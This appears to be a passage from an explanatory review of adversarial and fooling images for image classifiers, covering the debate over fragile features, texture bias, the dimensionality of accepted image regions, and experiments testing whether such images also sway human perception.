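A companion experiment has replicated less well. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training photographs to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network, and reported that ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the classifier was 42.2% accurate at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% accurate at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate. Removing fragile patterns from the data is evidently not enough to make a network robust.

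### Replies to the mislabelled-image experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might also contain faint versions of robust features. A linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on normal photographs when trained on the images with random labels, but 6.8%, worse than guessing, when trained on those with next-on-the-list labels. The second version of the experiment therefore gives better evidence. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the leak could explain a larger share than Goh's comparison implies.

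Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without the perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label the training photographs and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these photographs and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on normal photographs. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels reached 91% on real digits. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly copies the old one.

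Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbed images that seem to contain no useful features. The attack lowers the sum of two losses,

loss(target network, x + δ, wrong label) + average loss(ten other networks, x + δ, correct label),

so it looks for changes that fool one network and leave the others unaffected. The table compares it with PGD on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The last two columns describe a new network trained on the altered images with next-on-the-list labels.

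| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | New network gives the true label | New network gives the next label on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's images did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the true labels. It learned to call dogs frogs, as a person would have from the same images. Even with PGD, the new network followed the visible object more often than the perturbation in this test. With larger L2 changes, it followed the perturbation more often (33.2% versus 27.3%), so the preference for fragile patterns depends on the attack.

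Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile when the data contain no fragile patterns. The task was to tell almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones, which a simple classifier can do even if an attacker shifts every pixel value by 0.9. Nakkiran gave 10% of the 10,000 training images the wrong label and trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted nearly all of them. Changes of 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so its fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

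In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial images are bugs in this sense. They had meant to claim only that fragile features cause part of the problem, so fixing bugs alone will not remove it. They also used Nakkiran's result to answer Wallace. Nakkiran's images also carry labels from the attacked network, but a new network could not copy the attacked network's skill from them. Copying works only if the images contain patterns useful beyond the attacked network.

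### How many perturbed images are bugs

Crawford and colleagues estimated the two shares in 2026. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights, measured how far each perturbation moved the copies' average output, and divided this by the typical difference between normal images with the two labels. A value near 1 means the perturbation changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of object would, and a value near 0 means it affects only the attacked network. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks with a value below 0.1, which can be read as a rough estimate of the share due to bugs.

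| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

On an ordinary network, the smallest successful changes are thus mostly bugs, while nearly all successful changes at the usual budget of 8/255 exploit something the copies share. The two kinds also behave differently when someone slightly crops, rotates or recolours the image. Ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, whereas 85.7% of images made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label. A weakness of the measure is that it counts any flaw all five networks share as a feature, even if the flaw comes from their common design.

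Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that the fragile patterns should count as features. They built CIFAR-10 training sets containing mainly robust features or mainly non-robust (fragile) ones, and used four training methods on each. One method learned from labels, and the other three learned from images alone, for instance by filling in hidden patches. With robust features, every method kept at least 79% of the accuracy it achieved with normal photographs. With non-robust features, the worst method kept only 31%, although learning from labels worked well. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts that suit one way of training. However, they extracted the patterns from networks trained on labels, so other methods may depend on different fragile patterns. Faint changes easily fool CLIP, which also learned without a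 fixed list of labels.

The theory is harder to apply to the other attacks. Ilyas and colleagues altered whole images, so their experiment did not test whether one bright pixel carries a useful pattern. Among fooling images, the abstract patterns of 2014 often got the same label from a second network, which suggests that the networks had learned shared features. The nearly blank images of 2026 almost never did, so they look more like bugs in individual networks.

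### Texture instead of shape

A network can also go wrong by relying on clues that people see but treat as secondary. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, using a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. ResNet-50 labelled the result "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, followed by "indri", a kind of lemur, and "black swan".

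The full test has 1,200 such images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* gives the usual score:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

A network that gave 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 400 answers matching neither would have a shape bias of 25%, because the formula excludes the 400. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), people have a shape bias of about 95%, while standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture on 70% to 80% of trials.

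Networks' preference for texture over shape comes largely from the training images. Geirhos and Michaelis re-rendered ImageNet images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. When trained on these images, the same ResNet-50 architecture learned to rely on shape.

Newer models have narrowed the gap, though by how much is uncertain. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models rely much more on shape than traditional convolutional networks do, with large differences between kinds of object. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a network that relies more on shape because its training images were changed to imitate how human sight develops.

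The test itself is disputed, which makes any such progress hard to measure. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the "texture" in these images also includes colour and pieces of outline. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) likewise found that parts of the second object's shape were still visible. When *Visual Anagrams* removed the conflicting texture from the background and left it only on the object, the scores of ordinary networks rose by about as much as training on repainted images had raised them. A higher score can therefore mean only that a network is better at ignoring background texture, not that it recognises the overall shape.

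In *Hiding a plane with a pixel* (2020), Malhotra, Evans and Bowers added one telltale pixel to the training images of each class, and the networks came to rely on that shortcut instead of the object. People seem to behave differently. In *Feature blindness* (2022), Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers found that people learning to sort unfamiliar objects concentrated on shape and overlooked many other features, even ones that predicted the right answer better. Participants also tended to learn only one of several useful clues. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that human shape bias comes from limits built into human vision and thinking, whereas a network acquires a shape bias only if its training images reward it.

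The 2020 experiment shows that a network can give one pixel decisive weight, but not that ordinary training leads it to do so. Normal CIFAR-10 photographs have no telltale pixel, so the experiment is a weak explanation for the one-pixel attack. If networks had learned that a certain colour means "frog" wherever it appears, an attacker could move the altered pixel freely. In Vargas and Su's tests, moving it to a random place nearly always made the attack fail.

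The texture explanation fits many of the abstract fooling images well, such as the red stitching that a network classified as a baseball. It does not account for the images that look like static, and it does little to explain changes of 1/255, which leave both the texture and the shape of a photograph looking the same.

### How much of image space a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026). They consider all the images that a network gives a particular label with more than 90% confidence, and ask how many independent directions those images vary in. If the "cat" images vary in almost every direction, some of them are likely to lie close to any photograph of a dog.

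To collect samples, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is 90% confident. They then measure dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix):

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give exactly 3. Variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.4, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

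The other measure uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds some value μ is μ^(−d). The median ratio is therefore 2 on a line and 1.035 in 20 dimensions, so we can estimate d from the spread of the ratios. With a limited number of samples, the method underestimates large values of d, so the results for networks are lower bounds.

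| Images | Possible dimensions | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Two-neighbour estimate, network | Two-neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

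CLIP gives no fixed probability for a single text, so the researchers instead required a similarity of at least 0.6 between image and text, about twice what real photographs usually reach. The set of images matching a control text of random letters had about as many dimensions as the set matching "a photo of a bedroom", and the images in both sets looked like noise. The variety of real bedrooms therefore doesn't explain the huge dimension.

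A simplified model links dimension to vulnerability. If the accepted images form a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, the expected squared distance from a random image is roughly

(D − d)/6 + [√(d/6) − R]²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius, and the second term is zero if R is the larger. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3, so the model gets the trend right but does not reach the scale of real attacks.

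Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench ranking. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its accepted images had, and the further they lay from random noise. Even for the most robust networks, the accepted images had a participation ratio of about 250, 25 times that of photographs. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. Nobody had trained any of these networks to reduce dimension, so the comparison does not show whether lower dimension makes a network robust or both result from adversarial training.

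The two predictions, a high dimension and a short distance, are also partly the same observation. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is already 3,072. If a network becomes 90% confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples are still mostly noise and keep almost all of those dimensions. A larger change can lower the ratio. The result is still important because it means that a small change to nearly any noise image can make the network confidently classify it as a cat.

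Photographs also do not represent every image a person would accept. People recognise a cat in a drawing, or in a photograph with slight noise. Since noise can change each of the 3,072 values separately, the images people accept vary, strictly speaking, in all 3,072 directions. But slight noise has only a small effect on the participation ratio. Suppose photographs vary equally in ten directions, with a total variance of 190, close to that of CIFAR-10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255, raises the ratio only from 10 to about 13. Slight noise therefore cannot explain the gap between 10 and 3,060, but the true human figure is unknown. Measuring it would require people to judge images sampled from far outside any collection of photographs.

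Of the four explanations, this one fits fooling images best, because it is based on direct measurements of how many unrecognisable images a network accepts. It also quantifies the older argument that a discriminative model has to divide up all of image space. It suggests only a possible explanation for the one-pixel attack. If wrong labels lie close to an image in nearly every direction, some may lie along the few directions that a single pixel controls, but the theory does not predict how often.

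### Where the explanations agree and what they leave open

The four explanations mostly concern different stages of the same process, so several can be true at once. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Near-linear layers let many small changes to such a pattern add up. Training also hardly limits how a network labels images unlike photographs, so each label can cover an enormous range of them.

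| Explanation | What it accounts for best | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Tiny changes to every value, and confident labels for noise | One-pixel attacks, and why many small steps beat a single one |
| Fragile features | Transfer, and learning from images that look mislabelled | Images that fool only one network |
| Texture and other shortcuts | Fooling images built from repeated motifs | Static, and changes too faint to alter the texture |
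| Too many accepted images | Unrecognisable images with confident labels | Why training produces such large regions |

Salvatore and colleagues argue that fragile features cannot be the whole cause, because robust networks accept a narrower range of images overall instead of just ignoring certain patterns. But Ilyas and colleagues never claimed to have found the only cause, and ignoring thousands of fragile patterns might well narrow the range of images a network accepts.

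The one-pixel attack remains the hardest case for all four explanations, since none of them predicts that changing one pixel will alter the label of about a third of CIFAR-10 photographs. Repeating the mislabelled-image experiment with one-pixel changes would help explain the attack. If a new network trained on those images could label normal photographs, single pixels would carry generally useful patterns. If it learned only the wrong labels, as happened with Nakkiran's images, the attack would look more like a bug in each network.

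## Can people guess the label the machine gives to a meaningless image?

The argument from fooling images to a difference between networks and people has three steps:

1. A network gives an image a confident label, such as "robin".
2. People who look at the same image see no robin, and usually nothing at all.
3. Two systems that respond so differently to one image must process images in different ways.

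Nguyen and colleagues did not test their fooling images on people. Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran that test in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* and disputed the claim that people see nothing in the images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and ran five new experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, and largely defended that claim. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) questioned whether different answers from people and machines show that they recognise objects differently, because two systems can answer differently for reasons that have little to do with how they recognise objects.

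### Eight tests of people's guesses

Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. In seven of the eight tests, participants had to guess which answer the machine had given. In the other, they had to say what the image was. The researchers recruited 200 people online for each test except the last, for which they recruited 400.

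The table gives three measures of human-machine agreement. Zhou and Firestone reported the average for the first test only, and Dujmović and colleagues calculated the others from the public data.

| Images and choices | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns: network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% | 94% |
| Abstract patterns: network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% | 71% |
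| Abstract patterns: 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% | 79% |
| Abstract patterns: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% | 81% |
| Static: eight images to match to a label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% | 100% |
| Altered digits: nine other digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with an altered corner: two labels | 50% | 73.5% | 87% | 100% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface: two labels | 50% | 59.6% | 83% | 78% |

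The abstract patterns were 48 of the CPPN images from 2014. In the first test, a person might see a golden blob and choose between "bagel", the network's label, and "pinwheel". People could choose "bagel" from the colour alone, so the second test replaced "pinwheel" with the network's second-ranked label, "pretzel". Most people still tended to choose "bagel", and Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can notice more than superficial similarities.

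For the images that looked like static, people saw all eight at once, with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked which of the eight matched best. The digits came from an attack that changed up to 14% of the pixels. The original digit was not an answer choice, so people had to say what else the image might be.

Zhou and Firestone did not test faint changes spread over a whole photograph, and doubted that people could guess the network's label from those.

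### How much agreement "above chance" means

The 88% in the third test is the share of people who matched the network more often than expected by chance, and chance was one match in 48. A person who matched the network only twice in 48 tries counted towards the 88%, as did half of the people with exactly one match.

Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded people would score under this rule. If each guess has a 1 in 48 chance of matching, the probability of k matches in 48 trials is

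P(k) = C(48, k) · (1/48)^k · (47/48)^(48−k),

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 48. This gives 36.4% for no matches and 37.2% for one, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Adding half of the 37.2% to the 26.4% gives 45%. Nearly half of the blindfolded guessers would therefore count as agreeing with the network.

The real participants did much better than 45%, so they were not just guessing. But on average they matched the network on fewer than five of the 48 images, and none of the 335 people in the two 48-label tests matched it on half the images.

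*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, an independent reanalysis, counted people only if their own score was significantly above chance. The share fell from 98% to 81.2% in the first test and from 88% to 47.4% in the third. To pass the third test, a person had to match the network's label at least four times, which someone guessing at random would do about 2% of the time. About half of the participants in that test therefore still found something in the patterns that pointed to the network's label.

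Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović's team for the journal *eLife*, which published his signed review with the team's replies. He compared the dispute to testing a claim that a diet is totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even if most lose very little. Likewise, he argued, the number of people who scored above chance was enough to refute the description of fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Dujmović's team replied that Nguyen and colleagues had said only that such images were possible, and that Zhou and Firestone had claimed much more than a small effect when they wrote of "surprisingly universal agreement".

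Agreement also varied greatly between images. People easily matched the label "chainlink fence" to a pattern that looks like a chainlink fence, but a pattern that resembles its label is barely a fooling image. For about three quarters of the patterns, the label people chose most often was not the network's. Dujmović's team classed agreement as at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns. Firestone pointed out that agreement was numerically above chance for 39, so many of the 21 were probably too close to chance for the test to detect a difference.

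People's choices seem to be related to the network's, but only loosely. When Dujmović's team ranked the 48 labels for each image by how many people chose them, the network's label came ninth or tenth on average. If the choices were unrelated, the average would be between 24th and 25th.

The results for static and digits are harder to interpret. The same eight static images stayed on screen throughout, so people could rule out those they had already used, and agreement rose from trial to trial. But the trend line in the independent reanalysis starts at nearly 25% on the first trial, when nobody could have ruled anything out and chance was 12.5%. With the digits, people very often answered "8", whatever label the network had given, so the 16% average is weak evidence that people could tell what had misled the network.

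### What happens with other labels and other images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour and simple shapes, helped by wrong answers that were easy to reject. They tested this in five experiments with about 200 people each.

The first experiment used ten of the 48 patterns, with four labels for each. The network labelled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". Some people chose between "volcano" and three random labels, while others chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all things that can look like a glowing orange curve. Across the ten patterns, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time on average when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were plausible. Chance was 25%. The network had assigned its labels from all 1,000 ImageNet options, with more than 99% confidence.

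Firestone objected that the researchers had picked labels that they themselves thought fitted the images, then found that other people agreed. Dujmović's team agreed that this was a risk. The experiment therefore can't show how people would do with all 1,000 labels, but it does show that these patterns suggest several objects to a person, while the network strongly favours one.

Nguyen's team had made five patterns for each label. In a preliminary study, 100 people looked at the patterns for ten labels and picked the ones that looked most and least like each labelled object. A new group then chose from four labels for each of these best and worst images. They agreed with the network far more often than chance (25%) on the best images and significantly less often than chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. In their replies, Dujmović's team give the example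 of "tile roof", for which agreement was 75% on one image and about 17% on another.

If people and the network shared an idea of what a tile roof looks like, the choice of image should not matter so much. Firestone replied that he and Zhou had expected a mixture of readable and unreadable images, and that choosing the worst examples was bound to lower agreement.

The third experiment compared four kinds of fooling image from 2014. People chose from ten labels, so chance agreement with the machine was 10%. Agreement averaged 26% for images made to fool ImageNet networks. For images made to fool MNIST networks, which classify handwritten digits, it was 13.5% for regular patterns and 10.4% for static. Firestone noted that 13.5% was still significantly above chance. Dujmović's team attributed this to people's habit of answering "0" or "1", and found 10.2% agreement on the 16 of 20 images where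 the habit did not distort the result.

An earlier version of this experiment, reported in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), also measured how sure people were. Their confidence was far below the network's 99.6% for every kind of image. For the regular ImageNet patterns, agreement ranged from 5% to 59% across images.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers made their own static by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 assigned a label with more than 99% confidence. People saw three of these images and picked the one that matched a label and five example photographs. They agreed with each network 33.3% of the time, which is chance, and agreement was not significantly higher for any single image. Firestone called this the paper's most interesting contribution and accepted the result, but not the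 researchers' interpretation.

Zhou and Firestone's static-like images came from an evolutionary search, and many had a small visible shape near the centre. Whether people can guess the label therefore depends partly on how researchers made the image.

**Images that fool many networks.** Two networks often disagree about a fooling image, and nobody concludes from this that they work in fundamentally different ways. For the last experiment, Dujmović's team therefore searched 10,000 evolved images for 20 that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People again chose the networks' label well above chance when the alternatives were random, but significantly below chance when the alternatives were competing labels.

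Two randomly chosen networks gave these images the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. The 10% figure comes from the version with competing labels. The researchers had based those labels on what 20 other people said the images looked like, so people were likely to prefer them to the network's. Agreement was also less likely because one of the researchers had removed images that plainly showed the labelled object.

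This is close to a test of Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that if an attack's changes are visible and fool many accurate systems, people will tend to judge that its images resemble the target label. The result with random alternatives fits the conjecture, but the result with competing labels shows how limited the conjecture is, because an image can resemble its target and still resemble other things more.

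The experiments are consistent with Zhou and Firestone's modest claim, since many fooling images contain visible hints of their label. They do not support the stronger claim that people can reliably tell how a network will classify such images. Nguyen's description also fits some images, including the static that Dujmović's team made.

### When different answers hide similar processing

Firestone's 2020 paper is about whether different answers from people and machines show that they process images differently. It uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, and drop their toys because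 they have poor control of their hands.

A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuited to it, so researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language. It learned some words but never mastered the grammar, which suggests a real difference in competence.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and networks fairer:

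- **Give the network human limits.** A network receives exact pixel values, while a person sees a screen through eyes that blur fine detail. Some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on an ordinary screen, so a person's failure to notice them reveals nothing about how the brain recognises objects.
- **Give people the network's limits.** A person can describe a pattern as grey bars on a swirling background, which AlexNet could not do. But with only "crossword puzzle", "bagel", "starfish" and "school bus" to choose from, the same person may well pick "crossword puzzle".
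- **Fit the task to each system.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch reaches a critical size, when their accuracy suddenly collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. When another team chose patches by testing a network, its accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

The restriction to a list of labels matters most for fooling images. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. People can distinguish looking like a dog from being one, but a classifier has only the label "dog" for both.

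This explains why a network gives the orange curve some label, but not why it is so confident in "volcano". It could have divided the probability among volcanoes, lighters and table lamps, much as people divided their votes. Softmax may partly explain the confidence, because it turns modest leads in score into larger leads in probability. The difference in confidence between the network and people is therefore weaker evidence of different processing than the difference in the labels they chose.

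Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, show how much results can depend on the form of the test. They used distorted voice commands that a speech-recognition program identified but that listeners in earlier research could not write down. Their three tests each gave people two options, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When people heard each clip forwards and backwards, they picked the version containing speech 70.6% of the time. They chose the missing last word of a familiar phrase 67.6% of the time and the answer to a spoken sum 64.6% of the time.

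People can know more about a stimulus than they can report, but the distorted clips still contained a message to recover because they began as real sentences. The static that Dujmović's team used began as random pixels, and people given a similar forced choice showed no sign of seeing anything in it.

Firestone would attribute that failure to the limits of the eye. Dujmović and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that eyesight is the main explanation for fooling images in general. First, the same evolutionary method produced both patterns whose labels people could guess and patterns whose labels they couldn't, and there is no reason to think that only the second group relied on detail people can't see. Second, other attacks change an object's colour or turn it to an unusual angle. People see these changes and still name the object correctly, so the network must be relying on features that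 people can see but ignore.

Firestone accepted the first reason for the regular patterns but not for static. Researchers could settle the question by making static that still fools a network after it is blurred to imitate the human eye, then testing whether people can guess its label.

Some failures by networks do seem to persist when the test is fair. In Firestone's example, nine convolutional networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes are the same, a task that is trivial for people. Neither eyesight nor a list of labels explains this failure. The researchers who ran the test thought that networks whose signals travel only forwards were fundamentally unsuited to such tasks. However, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning.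 A failure by several networks may therefore reflect how they were designed or trained more than what networks can do.

Mistaken assumptions about people can also distort the comparison. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against scoring machines by an inflated idea of human competence. In the 48-label tests, for instance, many people answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read every label, so their 10% agreement may understate how well they could have done.

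Researchers also apply Firestone's distinction to newer systems. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses it to compare language models with people, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites it in its advice on designing tests.

Similar answers do not prove similar processing either. Someone who guesses why a machine said "bagel" may be reasoning about the machine rather than seeing a bagel. Agreement was almost the same when people were asked "What is this?" instead, but they could still see the list of labels. Zhou and Firestone acknowledge that their participants probably did not recognise most of the images spontaneously, and that the tests may measure deliberate thought more than perception. Images that change what people report seeing, without any mention of a machine, would be stronger evidence of similar processing.

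## Do perturbations made to fool networks also sway people and monkeys?

Zhou and Firestone mostly asked people to guess a machine's answer, and they left out the faint changes that first drew attention to adversarial images. Other researchers have tested whether those changes affect people, and asked them about the object in the picture instead. They have also recorded activity in the visual cortex of monkeys looking at altered pictures.

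### Images flashed for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, could not compute gradients through a brain, so they altered each photograph to fool ten networks at once and relied on the effect transferring to people. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does. This kept the attack from depending on detail that people cannot see. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 out of 255 (the L∞ limit), which is visible on a screen but does not hide the object.

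The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns. They then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The short display made people err even on normal photographs, so a small extra effect could show up in their error rate. It also left little time for later areas of the brain to send feedback to earlier ones, a kind of feedback the networks lacked.

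Any added pattern can make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the object. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright pattern fooled them 57% to 89% of the time.

People also did worse with the upright pattern than with the flipped one. Accuracy was lower in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person's results for one pair of labels. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the error rate rose by about 4 to 9 percentage points. Their Experiment 1 is the 2018 experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence about brief displays.

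In another condition, neither label was correct. Someone asked to choose between "cat" and "dog" might see an airplane altered towards "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40. People chose the targeted label more than half the time for all three pairs of labels. Noise that only made the pictures harder to recognise would not favour one wrong label over the other. The bias was clear in people's fastest answers but not significant in their slowest.

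The size of the changes weakens the result. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, convert the budget of 32 to an L2 distance of 48.7. They note that with an L2 budget above 20, an attacker could fool people by pasting in the target object.

Elsayed's team concluded that people with unlimited time are not fooled, but did not test this in a controlled experiment. Veerabadran's team later showed 50 people the cat and dog images with no time limit, and the participants mislabelled 13.5% of the altered images and 8.9% of the controls. Some of the original effect may therefore come from perturbations covering the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog.

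### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

For their next three experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and let people look for as long as they liked. In each trial, participants saw two altered copies of one photograph and chose, for example, which looked more cat-like. The researchers told participants to use their own judgement and said their answers would be compared with a machine's, but did not ask them to guess the machine's answers.

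About 390 people took part in each experiment. The table uses "cat" and "truck" as examples. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the percentage of choices in the direction the networks predicted, minus 50 and averaged over the four budgets.

| Experiment | The two pictures | Question | Bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat photograph altered to raise the networks' "cat" score, and the same photograph altered to lower it | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 |
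| 3 | A photograph of something else altered towards "cat", and the same photograph with that alteration mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 |
| 4 | A photograph of something else altered towards "cat", and the same photograph altered towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks of trials, which is more truck-like? | 5 to 7 |

Each design makes up for a weakness in another. In Experiment 2, one alteration might sharpen the cat and the other blur it, and people might simply prefer the sharper picture. Experiment 3 matches the strength and texture of the two alterations, but the mirrored one may be less noticeable once added to the photograph. A separate test confirmed that the pictures altered towards the target looked more distorted, although people's choices did not seem to depend on this.

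Experiment 4 deals with both problems by having people answer two questions about the same pair of pictures. Someone who always picked the sharper picture, or the more distorted one, would agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, averaging exactly 50% agreement. Its weakness is that the questions can seem absurd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

People's bias grew with the perturbation budget but was already statistically reliable at 2 steps out of 255. It also varied between target labels. Across individual images, it correlated only weakly (coefficients of 0.13 to 0.29) with the bias of a network the researchers had not used to make the images.

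The blurring layer mattered less than Elsayed's team had suspected. The 2023 study also used the layer but did not detect a reliably strong increase in human bias from adding it.

### Which networks make the more persuasive changes

If the effect arose because convolutional networks are built somewhat like the visual cortex, perturbations made with other designs should sway people less. Veerabadran's team compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which they call self-attention networks. They trained both on the same data, and the two had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet. In a repeat of Experiment 4, people chose the predicted picture 51.5% of the time with perturbations from convolutional networks and 52.5% with those from transformers. Both figures were reliably above 50%, but the difference between them was not statistically significant.

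Experiment 5 compared convolutional networks and transformers directly and gave a clearer result. Both pictures in a pair were altered toward the same target label with a perturbation budget of 16, one using convolutional networks and the other using transformers. People judged the picture altered using transformers closer to the target about 60% to 63% of the time.

The researchers think shape may explain this preference. On images with conflicting shapes and textures, the transformers had a shape bias of 46.9% and the convolutional networks 41.7%. The transformers' alterations also followed edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer the picture whose alteration contained more edges. But that correlation was only 0.16, and changes along edges may just be easier to see. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets, but one set could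 still have been easier to see.

Transformers compare distant parts of an image in a way that has no close counterpart in the visual cortex. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore attribute the shared sensitivity to subtle statistical patterns in the photographs that both people and networks pick up. This fits the theory that attacks exploit fragile but real features of images, though these experiments did not isolate any such feature.

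### Why being biased is different from being fooled

People who pick one of two omelette pictures as more cat-like still see both as omelettes. When the researchers showed single pictures and asked what they contained, people made few errors even at a perturbation budget of 16, whereas a network usually changes its answer when given such a picture.

A forced choice between two copies can reveal an influence far too weak to change what a person sees. Suppose a person's impression of how cat-like a picture is varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1, and an alteration raises the impression of one picture by d. The chance of choosing that picture is

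P = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rate of 52% requires a d of only about 0.07. Both pictures look equally like an omelette, so that part of the impression cancels out and the small difference decides the choice. If the person instead has to name the object, and "omelette" leads "cat" by 5 units, the alteration cuts the lead to 4.93 and the answer stays the same. To fool the person, it would have to remove the whole lead.

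In Experiment 4, at a budget of 2, people's choices matched the alteration 52% of the time, as would be expected if they guessed on 96% of trials and followed the alteration on the other 4%. On the same kind of choice, the output of a network not used to make the images matched the alteration 85.3% of the time. The alterations thus sway people and networks in the same direction, but they sway networks much more. Inattention may explain a little of the gap, because distracted people guess.

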